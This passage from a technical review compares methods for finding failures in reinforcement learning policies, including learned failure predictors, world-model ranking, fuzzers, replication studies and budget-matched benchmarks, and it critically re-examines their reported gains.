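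Replaying training failures, beginning with the most recent, needs no predictor. For the median humanoid, it was 11 times as fast as random testing. It was useless for driving because the policy had trained on unusually sharp bends, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test. The finished policy passed on all of those tracks.

The predictor relies on weak and strong versions of a policy failing in similar ways. That assumption might not hold if a humanoid only learned to run late in training. The training record would then contain few falls at running speed, and the predictor might direct the search towards poses from which a slow walker tends to fall. The assumption held well enough in both tasks that Uesato and colleagues tried.

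### From ranking a pool to searching for a start

The most dangerous start in a random pool may be much less dangerous than one a tester could construct. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents INDAGO, a tool that repeatedly alters a configuration to raise its predicted chance of failure. The prediction again comes from a classifier trained on the configurations and outcomes logged during the policy's training.

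INDAGO can search by hill climbing or genetic search. Hill climbing makes several altered copies of a configuration, keeps the one with the highest prediction and repeats. Genetic search, as in STARLA, combines and alters the best members of a population. Either can start from random configurations or from failures in the training log. To choose an alteration, INDAGO can calculate which setting most influences the prediction. In a parking task, for example, it might turn the car further away from its target space.

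Each method proposed 100 configurations, and the researchers ran the policy from all of them. They repeated this ten times for parking, a walking humanoid and DonkeyCar, a simulator in which a car follows a track using camera images. Outcomes for the humanoid and DonkeyCar vary between runs, so a configuration counted as a failure only if the policy failed in more than five of ten attempts. The table shows the average number of failures per 100 configurations for searches that used the most influential setting.

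| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking a random pool | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random configurations | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from training failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search from random configurations | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic search from training failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The totals show that the training log is informative, but the searches' advantage over ranking came mostly from starting with known failures. When they started from random configurations, the searches beat ranking only on the humanoid. In parking, replaying the training failures unchanged produced 31 failures, more than any search. In DonkeyCar, replay produced 13, about as many as hill climbing but far fewer than genetic search.

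To test INDAGO without useful known failures, Biagiola and Tonella trained new policies on easier versions of the tasks. After they removed the earliest episodes, the logs held only 17 failures for parking and 13 for DonkeyCar. They replaced the classifier with a model that predicts how close an episode comes to failure, measured for example by how far the car strays from the centre of the track. Hill climbing from random configurations with this model found an average of 3 failures in parking, 12 on the humanoid and 10 in DonkeyCar, compared with 1, 1 and 2 from replaying training failures.

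Near misses are therefore useful data when failures are scarce. With the original classifier, the same search found only 3 failures in each task. The trial did not test ranking a random pool with the new model, so it does not show how much the search itself contributed.

The failures also appear to be avoidable. When the researchers resumed training on the configurations that had caused them, the policies learned to complete every one.

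### Searching for different failures

A search that maximises predicted risk can keep returning to the same fault. In the parking task, genetic search found twice as many failures as hill climbing, but its failing configurations were nearly all alike. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the configurations into clusters and measured how evenly each method's failures were spread across them, from 0 per cent if all fell in one cluster to 100 per cent if the spread was even. Genetic search scored 2 per cent and hill climbing 93 per cent.

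In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended the tool to search for tests that both have a high predicted chance of failure and differ greatly from the tests already chosen. The extended version, INDAGO-Nexus, finds the best available trade-offs between these two aims. It usually selects a "knee point", where improving on either aim would mean giving up a lot of the other.

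Failures were grouped by what the policy did, and each group counted as one unique failure. In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 unique failures against 5 for INDAGO's genetic search, even though it found fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5). In DonkeyCar, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 unique failures against 3. On the humanoid, both methods found only one unique failure.

INDAGO-Nexus also took 18 to 67 per cent less time to find its first failure. Their stopping rules may explain some of this difference. INDAGO searches for a fixed time before proposing each configuration, whereas INDAGO-Nexus can stop when its results no longer improve. In parking, INDAGO's time to a first failure barely varied across 50 runs, as one would expect if the time limit largely determined it.

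### Predicting the whole episode

All these predictors estimate an outcome directly from a configuration, without using the steps in between. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on the step-by-step records that most training logs also contain. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment changes after each action. The tester can then generate an "imagined" episode, a sequence of predicted steps, without running the simulator.

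For a new configuration, DreamTest works as follows:

1. It converts the configuration into an initial internal state.
2. It predicts the action the tested policy would take.
3. It updates the internal state, with some randomness, using that action and the original configuration.
4. It predicts whether the episode ends at this step and, if so, whether it ends in failure.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a maximum length, H.

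Let dₜ be the predicted chance that an episode ends at step t if it has lasted that long, and yₜ the predicted chance that an ending there is a failure. The chance of ending at step t is then (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁)dₜ, and the score of one imagined episode is

score = Σₜ (chance of ending at step t) × yₜ.

Suppose an imagined episode has three steps, with d = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and y = 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. It ends at these steps with probability 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so its score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.605. DreamTest generates several episodes for each configuration and averages their scores. The average is useful only for ranking configurations, because failures are deliberately over-represented in the training data.

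The predicted actions come from a model trained on the log to imitate the policy. This model explained 82 per cent of the variation in the real policy's actions in parking and 79 per cent on the humanoid, but only 64 per cent in DonkeyCar, where the policy acts on images. A ranking can still be useful despite such errors if dangerous configurations score higher than safe ones.

Xu and colleagues measured ranking quality by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of real failures among the top-ranked configurations as the tester moves down the list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores the failure rate. When they judged the rankings by the finished policy's actual performance, DreamTest scored 0.120 in parking, 0.198 on the humanoid and 0.422 in DonkeyCar. The best of five simpler predictors scored 0.061, 0.177 and 0.304, and random orders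 would have scored 0.014, 0.066 and 0.128. All the rankings were far from perfect, and DreamTest's lead on the humanoid was not statistically significant.

### Ranking compared with search

The main trial gave every method 50 simulator runs. Ranking scored a pool of 3,000 random candidates and ran the top 50. Genetic search and hill climbing started from failures in the training log and could score up to 5,000 candidates for each configuration they proposed. The table shows the average number of novel failures, which excludes configurations already logged as failures. The scores come from groups of ten separately trained models.

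| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest with genetic search | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest with hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best result with any other predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Random testing and the fuzzer MDPFuzz | 0.5 to 0.7 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |

DreamTest's best result beat the best competing predictor by 29 per cent in parking, 22 per cent on the humanoid and 79 per cent in DonkeyCar, although the humanoid difference could be due to chance. INDAGO-Nexus, which the researchers could run only on parking, found 5.7 novel failures.

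No search method was best in every environment. In parking, ranking found fewer than seven failures, although a pool of 3,000 configurations would contain about 42 if 1.4 per cent of configurations fail. Ranking can only choose from its pool, while hill climbing could construct dangerous configurations that the pool did not contain. The three methods were about equally good on the humanoid, where failures are more common, and ranking was clearly best in DonkeyCar.

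Averaging ten models helped as much as choosing the right search method. With ranking, DreamTest found 12.7 novel failures on the humanoid using one model and 21.5 using ten. In DonkeyCar, it found 7.7 using one model and 12.2 using ten. Separately trained models make different mistakes, so averaging them makes a safe configuration less likely to be ranked at the top by mistake.

DreamTest's gain over random testing on DonkeyCar is hard to interpret. The finished policy failed on 12.8 per cent of tracks from the training log, so 50 similar tracks would produce about six failures. Random testing found fewer than one on average, so the new random tracks seem to have been much easier than the logged ones. DreamTest found at least 17 times as many failures as random testing, but only about twice as many as would be expected from 50 random tracks at the logged failure rate.

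The number of simulator runs also excludes the time needed to prepare a search. Training one world model took about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, so the group of DonkeyCar models needed about ten hours of training. If one test takes 30 seconds, random testing could run 1,200 tests in that time and find up to about 17 failures. DreamTest makes more sense when tests are slow or when the tester can reuse the models for many searches. Once trained, the group of models scores 3,000 candidates in about 30 seconds.

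Search can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the predictor. In DonkeyCar, hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours, while ranking took about half an hour. Hill climbing was slow because small changes to a difficult track often made it invalid, for example by making it cross itself.

### Shortening the imagined episode

Xu and colleagues tested how much of the episode DreamTest needs to predict by shortening the imagined episodes without retraining the model. The table shows the resulting area under the precision–recall curve, this time calculated against the outcomes in the training log.

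| Length of imagined episode | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| One step | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| A quarter of H | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Half of H | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Full length, H | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Random ranking, for comparison | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |

With no imagined steps, DreamTest's ranking is barely better than a random order. This comparison overstates the value of imagined episodes, however, because DreamTest learns during training to predict failure only from the last state of an episode. With a shortened episode, it must predict from a kind of state for which it had no training target.

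A fairer comparison keeps the trained network but adds a new classifier that predicts failure directly from the network's representation of the configuration. This classifier scored 0.121 in parking, 0.205 on the humanoid and 0.177 in DonkeyCar. Imagined episodes therefore helped greatly in DonkeyCar and somewhat in parking, but made no clear difference on the humanoid. The humanoid's starting pose and velocity may largely determine whether it falls, while whether a car fails depends on how it handles each bend.

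### Outcomes that no longer hold

A training log records how earlier versions of a policy performed. Xu and colleagues reran thousands of logged configurations with the finished policy and found that many outcomes had changed. The last column is an estimate based on the failure rates in the logs.

| Task | Configurations rerun | Outcomes changed | Failure to pass | Pass to failure | Recorded failures that now pass |
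|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 | 20 | about 60% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 | 406 | about 59% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 | 291 | about 38% |

The log is much less reliable for failures than for outcomes overall. In parking and on the humanoid, more than half of the configurations recorded as failures passed the second time. The overall share of changed outcomes looks small because most configurations pass both times.

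Some changes happen by chance, without the policy improving or getting worse. If a configuration leads to failure half the time, two runs from it will end differently half the time. On the humanoid, the similar numbers of changes in both directions suggest that many of them were due to chance. Training also adds random actions for exploration, so a failure recorded during training may be due to an action that the finished policy would not take.

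A predictor that identifies past failures well can still be poor at finding the current policy's failures. In the INDAGO trial, 62 per cent of the humanoid configurations that the classifier labelled as failures were recorded as failures in the log. But when the researchers used the classifier to rank a random pool and ran the finished policy, only about 1 in 100 of the selected configurations counted as a failure. A stricter rule probably explains some of this gap, since a configuration counted only if the policy failed in more than half of ten runs.

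DreamTest still outperformed the other predictors on the new outcomes, although its parking score fell from 0.156 to 0.120. A tester can check whether a log is still useful by rerunning a random sample of its configurations, which takes little compute.

### Searches that return to known failures

A search that starts from known failures can propose them again. In DonkeyCar, genetic search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of failures in the log, leaving 3.8 novel ones. Ranking produced fewer failures in total, but 12.2 of them were novel.

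Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was too accurate for this kind of search. It correctly gave high scores to tracks around a known crash, so the genetic search tended to stay there. Less accurate predictors may have let the search move elsewhere. In a typical run, genetic search covered about one group of similar crashes, while ranking covered almost five.

INDAGO's highest totals are also in doubt because the original count did not exclude repeats. Genetic search found 42 DonkeyCar failures when it began from training failures and only 5 when it began from random configurations, and some of the 42 may have been old failures.

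A repeated failure is still a valid counterexample if the finished policy fails again. A tester who only needs to show that a policy is unsafe should replay the log first, because this takes little computation and sometimes works immediately. A tester looking for new faults needs to exclude repeats and near-copies. Xu and colleagues treat two configurations as the same only if all their values match to four decimal places, so a slightly altered copy counts as new. They also compare groups of failures separately, which partly corrects for this.

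### Ranking by human judgement of difficulty

Some testers have no training log, perhaps because another company supplied the policy. They can still use Lin and colleagues' Prior Random Testing, which spaces tests evenly but favours starts that a person judges difficult.

The method chooses a new starting configuration one setting at a time. After choosing each value, it considers only the earlier tests with similar values for that setting. A confidence parameter controls how close each value stays to the point the selection rule gives. The running time grows with the square of the number of tests.

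The table compares the average number of tests before the first failure. For random testing it uses 1/p.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing (1/p) | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |

Human judgement made the search seven to nine times as fast as random testing in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, but only 1.7 times as fast in the humanoid task. Lin and colleagues report needing at least 50 per cent fewer tests in every task, but the humanoid reduction is 41 per cent when measured against 1/p, the expected number of random tests. In the worst of 20 humanoid searches, their method needed 1,461 tests, compared with 3,069 for random testing.

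The fuzzers, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, use rewards to guide their search, which explains some of their poor results. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so the fuzzers cannot use reward to tell which successes were close to failure. In MountainCar, low-reward successes surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found its first failure after only 96 tests.

That figure leaves out the runs used for preparation. Lin and colleagues first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random configurations from which the policy had succeeded. Including those runs, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100 runs in MountainCar, more than random testing did. A tester who had already run those configurations for another purpose could still reuse them without any extra runs.

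Prior Random Testing works best when failures form a solid region around the starts that a person would consider difficult. To see how common this is, the team trained policies for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and MountainCar with several learning algorithms, then ran up to 100,000 tests in each case. In plots of the results, many failures formed blocks roughly where expected, whichever algorithm had trained the policy, but others were isolated points far from those blocks.

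The blocks also offer some indirect support for training a predictor on weaker versions of a policy. If policies trained with different algorithms fail in similar places, the task itself must make those places difficult, and an earlier version of the same policy may fail there too. Isolated failure points are a problem for every method that relies on nearby tests, because a successful test right next to one doesn't reveal it.

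Nobody can draw a similar map for the humanoid's 47 starting settings, so the shape of its failure regions remains unknown.

### Moving a hazard towards the robot

A tester can also use each rollout of the finished policy to choose the next configuration. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It places a hazardous object in an otherwise ordinary scene, somewhere the robot's arm is likely to move or grasp.

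If the robot avoids a violation, the method finds the point where the robot's hand came closest to the object and moves the object towards that point. For violations that involve grasping, it instead uses the nearest point where the gripper closed. If the new position would make objects overlap, it halves the distance and tries again. The search needs neither a training log nor access to the policy's internals, and it adapts to the tested policy's behaviour.

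Within 10 such adjustments, the method caused the intended violation in 64.9 to 95.5 per cent of trials, depending on which of six policies the team tested. Its average success rate was highest, above 95 per cent, for violations that can happen in a single moment, and was 66.1 per cent for those that require one event to follow another. In most unsafe runs, the robot was still working on its task, so most violations did not come from policies that had stopped functioning.

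Zhang and colleagues deliberately put the hazard in the robot's way and checked beforehand that another policy could cause the violation in the same scene, so these rates do not measure how often the robots would cause harm in ordinary use. Because the task remained possible, the results still show that the tested policies often fail to avoid a hazard near their usual path.

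## Replications and independent comparisons under equal budgets

The methods' own developers ran most of the trials described so far and chose the tasks, budgets and competing methods. When other teams repeated some of this work, several reported gains shrank or disappeared. These replications mostly concern fuzzers, and none includes a risk critic or a failure predictor, so they test guided search in general but not ranking by learned risk.

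### MDPFuzz and its replication

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *MDPFuzz*, presented a fuzzer that keeps a pool of starting configurations and works as follows:

1. Run the policy from random configurations and from slightly altered copies of them. A configuration's sensitivity is the change in total reward divided by the size of the alteration.
2. Pick a configuration from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity.
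3. Alter it slightly and run the policy.
4. If the policy crashes, record the configuration. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it earned less reward than its parent or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.

To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs covered a sequence:

d = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ).

The densities p come from two statistical models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A low d means the sequence is unfamiliar. This part of the method is called coverage guidance, by analogy with software fuzzers that look for inputs that run new parts of a program. Pang and colleagues reported that coverage guidance helped MDPFuzz find more crashes in 12 hours, but they did not compare MDPFuzz with random testing.

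*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) reports serious bugs in the published MDPFuzz code. In Coop Navi, where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the code filled the pool with the final states of episodes instead of their starting states. The version without coverage guidance existed for only one task, and it still spent time calculating the coverage it ignored.

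After the code was fixed, the versions with and without coverage guidance were each run three times on the four original tasks, for 12 hours each, or 24 in CARLA. The version without coverage guidance found more failures in every task except CARLA. It was also much faster, and outside CARLA it needed less than 6 hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in 12.

Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote both versions from scratch to separate speed from the quality of the guidance, and gave each 5,000 tests, including 1,000 random ones to fill the pool. They added random testing and three more tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, in which a taxi carries passengers around a grid. The version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures as the version with it in all seven tasks. It found 175 per cent more in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and 33 per cent more in CARLA.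 They also tried 20 combinations of settings for the coverage model, and none justified its use.

Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so favouring sensitive, low-reward configurations seems to help. In the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods performed about equally. Its policy failed in only about 0.5 per cent of cases, which made it the hardest of the seven to test. Lin and colleagues later found no advantage for MDPFuzz in this task either. A method that helps only when failures are common is of limited use, because random testing already finds common failures quickly.

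### Six methods with 12 hours each

The broadest comparison is the benchmark that Kang and colleagues published in July 2026. They ran random testing and five fuzzers for 12 hours on the same hardware and repeated each search five times. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication's findings. The other four fuzzers use different kinds of guidance:

- **CureFuzz** trains one neural network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on the states visited so far. Large copying errors mark unfamiliar states. It also favours configurations that earn low reward or whose outcome changes greatly after a small alteration.
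- **SeqDivFuzz** stops a run early if its sequence of states resembles earlier ones.
- **QDFuzz** sorts runs by the policy's behaviour and tries to find a low-reward run for each kind of behaviour.
- **G-Model** uses a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, to propose configurations.

The table shows the average number of crashes, the number of tests and the share of tests that crashed. It includes only crashes that a second policy avoided from the same start. Two crashes count as different if their starting configurations or trajectories differ, so nearly identical crashes count separately.

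| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.19%) |
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.61%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.92%) |
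| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.81%) |

Random testing came second on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and on MountainCar it was only 2 per cent behind MDPFuzz. MDPFuzz ran fewer tests than random testing in every environment, and its lead came from a larger share of its tests crashing. Kang and colleagues instead attribute the lead largely to MDPFuzz's speed.

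They also suggest that random testing does well on simple tasks because the policies there are less robust. But in their own results, the policy for the more complex CARLA task failed most often. A better explanation is that simple tasks take less time to simulate. Random testing ran about ten or more MountainCar tests per second, but each CARLA test took about 18 seconds.

On CARLA, three of the five fuzzers found more crashes than random testing. MDPFuzz's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 per cent of the average, so with five runs its lead over random testing is less than two standard errors. G-Model's lead was much smaller, at 31 crashes, but it is more reliable because G-Model's results were very consistent.

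CureFuzz did far worse in the 2026 benchmark than in its developers' trial. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported 658 BipedalWalker crashes for CureFuzz, 281 for G-Model and 126 for MDPFuzz, again in 12 hours. In the 2026 benchmark, MDPFuzz found about 12 times as many crashes as CureFuzz. The two studies used different versions of MDPFuzz, which probably explains part of the reversal. The developers did not include random testing, so their trial could not show whether any of the three methods was worth using instead.

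CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early in the benchmark, within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker, because they discard starting configurations aggressively. CureFuzz began each BipedalWalker run with 1,000 configurations and found exactly 1,000 crashes every time. This suggests that it discards a configuration after one crash. If so, a larger initial pool might have raised its total.

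### Number and variety of crashes

To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped similar crashes, once by starting configuration and once by the policy's behaviour. The table gives the average number of groups and omits MountainCar because the methods barely differed there.

| Method | BipedalWalker, configurations | BipedalWalker, behaviours | CARLA, configurations | CARLA, behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
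| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the number of crashes trades off against their variety. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but only two groups of behaviour, while SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes and 8.4 groups. G-Model was an exception, finding more crashes than random testing and the most varied behaviour of all. On BipedalWalker, the three methods that found the most crashes also found the most groups, so there was no such trade-off in behaviour. SeqDivFuzz started from varied terrain there but found only two kinds of crash.

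The variety of crashes matters when engineers use them to repair a policy. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on each method's crashes, then searched the retrained policies with all six methods. In the policy retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7 per cent more. This policy's failure rate on 1,000 random configurations rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent, and most of these failures were on terrain that it had crossed before retraining.

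In this experiment, retraining on only 85 crashes from SeqDivFuzz reduced every method's crash count by between 2 and 79.5 per cent, but the failure rate on random configurations stayed at 1.6 per cent. Finding fewer crashes after repair is therefore weak evidence that a policy has become safer, especially if the same search supplied the training data.

The methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starting configurations. Kang and colleagues infer that the methods explore different regions and that testers should combine them. Combining them may well help, but chance would also produce a low overlap. If a terrain has 15 sections, each of four possible types, there are about 1.07 billion possible terrains. If 1.81 per cent of these cause a crash, there are about 19 million crash-causing terrains. Two random searches that found 8,026 and 11,945 of them would have only about five in common.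 The overlap between two runs of the same method would be a useful baseline.

There is also some evidence that the crashes found by different methods resemble each other. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the last 25 steps before crashes found by one method, and these were 93 to 100 per cent accurate on crashes found by the other methods. However, a robot that is already falling may look much the same whatever caused the fall.

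### Why guided search wins easily in some trials

A budget in hours rewards cheap tests, while a budget in executions rewards well-chosen ones. Suppose a guided test takes k times as long as a random one, and that guided tests fail at rate h and random ones at rate p. Under a budget in hours, the guided search finds more failures only if

h / p > k.

On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's tests were 3.1 times as likely to crash as random ones but took 3.4 times as long, so it found slightly fewer crashes in 12 hours than random testing did. MDPFuzz's tests were 1.8 times as likely to crash and took 1.2 times as long, so it found more crashes than either. QDFuzz would have found the most if each method had run the same number of tests.

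A trial that set its budget in executions did favour the idea behind QDFuzz. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every search ten times. They tried two versions of the idea. MAP-Elites keeps the lowest-reward run for each kind of behaviour, while Novelty Search looks only for new behaviour. On BipedalWalker, MAP-Elites found 30 per cent more failures than random testing, Novelty Search found 56 per cent more, and MDPFuzz found 17 per cent more.

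The extra time that guidance takes matters less when simulation is slow. QDFuzz took about 0.23 seconds longer than random testing on each BipedalWalker test. The same delay would add only about 1 per cent to an 18-second CARLA test. This helps explain why DreamTest could still look efficient in a trial limited to 50 simulator runs, even though it needed hours of preparation.

Base failure rates explain much of the remaining difference. With p between 1.1 and 7.2 per cent, the gain in rollouts can be at most 1/p, or 14- to 91-fold. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes, a rate low enough to allow their gain of more than 3,000-fold. Their predictor also learned from failures recorded during training, while the fuzzers in the benchmark had no such data.

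The benchmark also does not measure the time to a first violation. At the crash rates in the table, random testing would find its first crash after about 8 seconds on MountainCar, 5 seconds on BipedalWalker and 5 minutes on CARLA. A tester who needed only one counterexample would have little reason to set up a fuzzer for these policies. Guidance is far more valuable for the humanoid, where random testing took an average of 77 hours.

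### Starting states that no policy can survive

A search for failures tends to favour extreme starting states, including some from which no policy could avoid failure. Counting those failures can make a useless search look successful.

One remedy is to generate only starts that a good policy could handle. For BipedalWalker, He and colleagues put flat ground at the beginning of the course and between obstacles, so the robot has room to recover. This needs no extra simulation, but someone must know what makes a task impossible, which is much harder for a CARLA configuration with 66 numbers.

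Kang and colleagues' check with a second policy does not need that knowledge. If the second policy succeeds, the task was possible, at least on that run. In random tests, the second policies never failed on MountainCar or BipedalWalker and failed on 2.5 per cent of CARLA configurations.

When both policies fail from the same start, the crash may have been unavoidable, or both policies may be at fault. Suppose a search produces 100 crashes, of which 20 were unavoidable, and the second policy also fails on 30 of the 80 avoidable ones. The check correctly discards the 20 but also discards 30 real faults, leaving 50. This can happen even if the second policy rarely fails in random tests, because a guided search targets difficult starts. The check may therefore penalise the methods that are best at finding such starts.

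Training a second policy can take a lot of computing time. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one from the tested policy's own logs, without further simulation, and used it to find starts from which the tested policy could have earned more reward. This was much faster than training the original policy, but a policy that learns from another's records may share its weaknesses.

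*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second policy with a planner. Its tool, AIProbe, generates varied configurations and uses the planner to search the simulator for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely. AIProbe attributes a failure to the policy if the planner finds such a sequence, and to the environment if it doesn't.

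The effect was large in Lava, a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. An agent with an accurate model of the grid failed an average of 6,815 of 10,000 tasks, and the planner found that all of them were impossible. In the same study, CureFuzz recorded about 214,000 failures for this agent in 12 hours, the highest total in the comparison. Almost all of those tasks were probably impossible too, so the failures may not have revealed any faults in the agent.

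The planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 configurations in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. It could not check BipedalWalker, because small numerical errors make that simulator's outcomes vary. AIProbe recorded 7,880 failures in 10,000 BipedalWalker tests, whereas 1.81 per cent of Kang and colleagues' random tests crashed. AIProbe's tests allowed 2,000 steps instead of 300, which may explain some of the gap, but many of its terrains may also have been impassable.

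Finding a plan that avoids a failure also doesn't necessarily mean that a policy could have avoided it. The planner can try an action, see what happens and go back, while a policy must act on what it observes at the time. For example, a car may be able to avoid a pedestrian hidden behind a van only if it brakes before the pedestrian becomes visible. The planner can find this solution, but a policy would brake that early only if it slowed down near every parked van.

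### What a fair comparison must report

Reports should give the budget in hours and executions, along with the number of simulated steps and any preparation. They also need to define "execution" carefully. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz needed about one mutation per MountainCar crash, but their totals work out to about 76 tests per crash. The two figures must measure different things, and a tester can use only the number of tests to estimate how much simulation to expect.

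Every comparison should include random testing and use the same rule for detecting failures across all methods. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, where they repeated a trial of MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to change the traffic and weather while a car is driving. The original trial had reported that MORLOT outperformed random testing.

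MORLOT's published code turned off the simulator's collision sensors by default for random testing and relied on calculated distances, which often stayed just above zero during a collision. Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three routes, for four hours each time. The average numbers of violations, summed over the three routes, were 8.3 for random testing with the sensors off, 26.9 for random testing with them on, and 28.0 for MORLOT. MORLOT's apparent threefold advantage came almost entirely from how the code detected collisions. A redesigned version of MORLOT later beat random testing.

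The same reasoning applies to learned risk scores. A comparison should count a failure only when the unmodified policy breaks the safety rule in the simulator, and should apply the same feasibility check to every method. Reporting each method's failure count before and after that check would show how many failures the check removed.

Five repetitions are often too few. Given the variation Kang and colleagues saw on CARLA, a study would need roughly a dozen runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between MDPFuzz and random testing. Repeating runs does not remove every source of disagreement. In Taxi, Mazouni and colleagues found that MDPFuzz produced 27 per cent fewer failures than random testing, whereas Mazouni and Gotlieb found that it produced more, although both trials allowed 5,000 tests. Researchers can trace such differences when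 code and policies are published.

Measures of variety should use the same number of failures from each method, because a larger sample includes more kinds by chance. If a policy has ten equally common kinds of failure, 10 randomly chosen failures include 6.5 kinds on average, while 50 include almost all ten. A method that finds five times as many failures could therefore appear better at finding different kinds even if its search was no more varied.

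## Comparison with exhaustive simulation, and what a search without violations shows

Comparing methods under equal budgets shows which one finds the most failures, but only an exhaustive run can count how many they all missed.

### What a grid costs

A grid with k values in each of d dimensions needs kᵈ rollouts, one per point. The table shows how long some grids would take at the speed of Kang and colleagues' random tests.

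| Test space | Values per dimension | Rollouts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, starting position only | 10,000 | 10⁴ | 12 minutes |
| BipedalWalker, 15 dimensions | 10 | 10¹⁵ | 3 million years |
| CARLA, the 63 dimensions that the fuzzers vary | 2 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 5 trillion years |

Hardware a thousand times faster would let exhaustive simulation cover only three more dimensions in the same time, at ten values per dimension, and the BipedalWalker grid would still take 3,000 years.

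Whether exhaustive simulation is feasible depends more on the number of distinct settings than on the number of dimensions. If BipedalWalker's terrains differed only in the types of their 15 sections, with four types possible for each, there would be 1.07 billion terrains, and testing them all would take 3.3 years on one machine or little more than a day on 1,000. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) say in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that state spaces are too vast to test exhaustively. That is true of most realistic tasks, but a tester should calculate how long exhaustive testing would take before ruling it out.

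### What a full grid misses

A failing region can lie between the points of a grid. If failures occupy an interval a fifth as wide as the grid spacing, the chance that a grid point falls inside it is only one in five. A grid could easily miss the isolated failure points that Lin and colleagues plotted in small control tasks.

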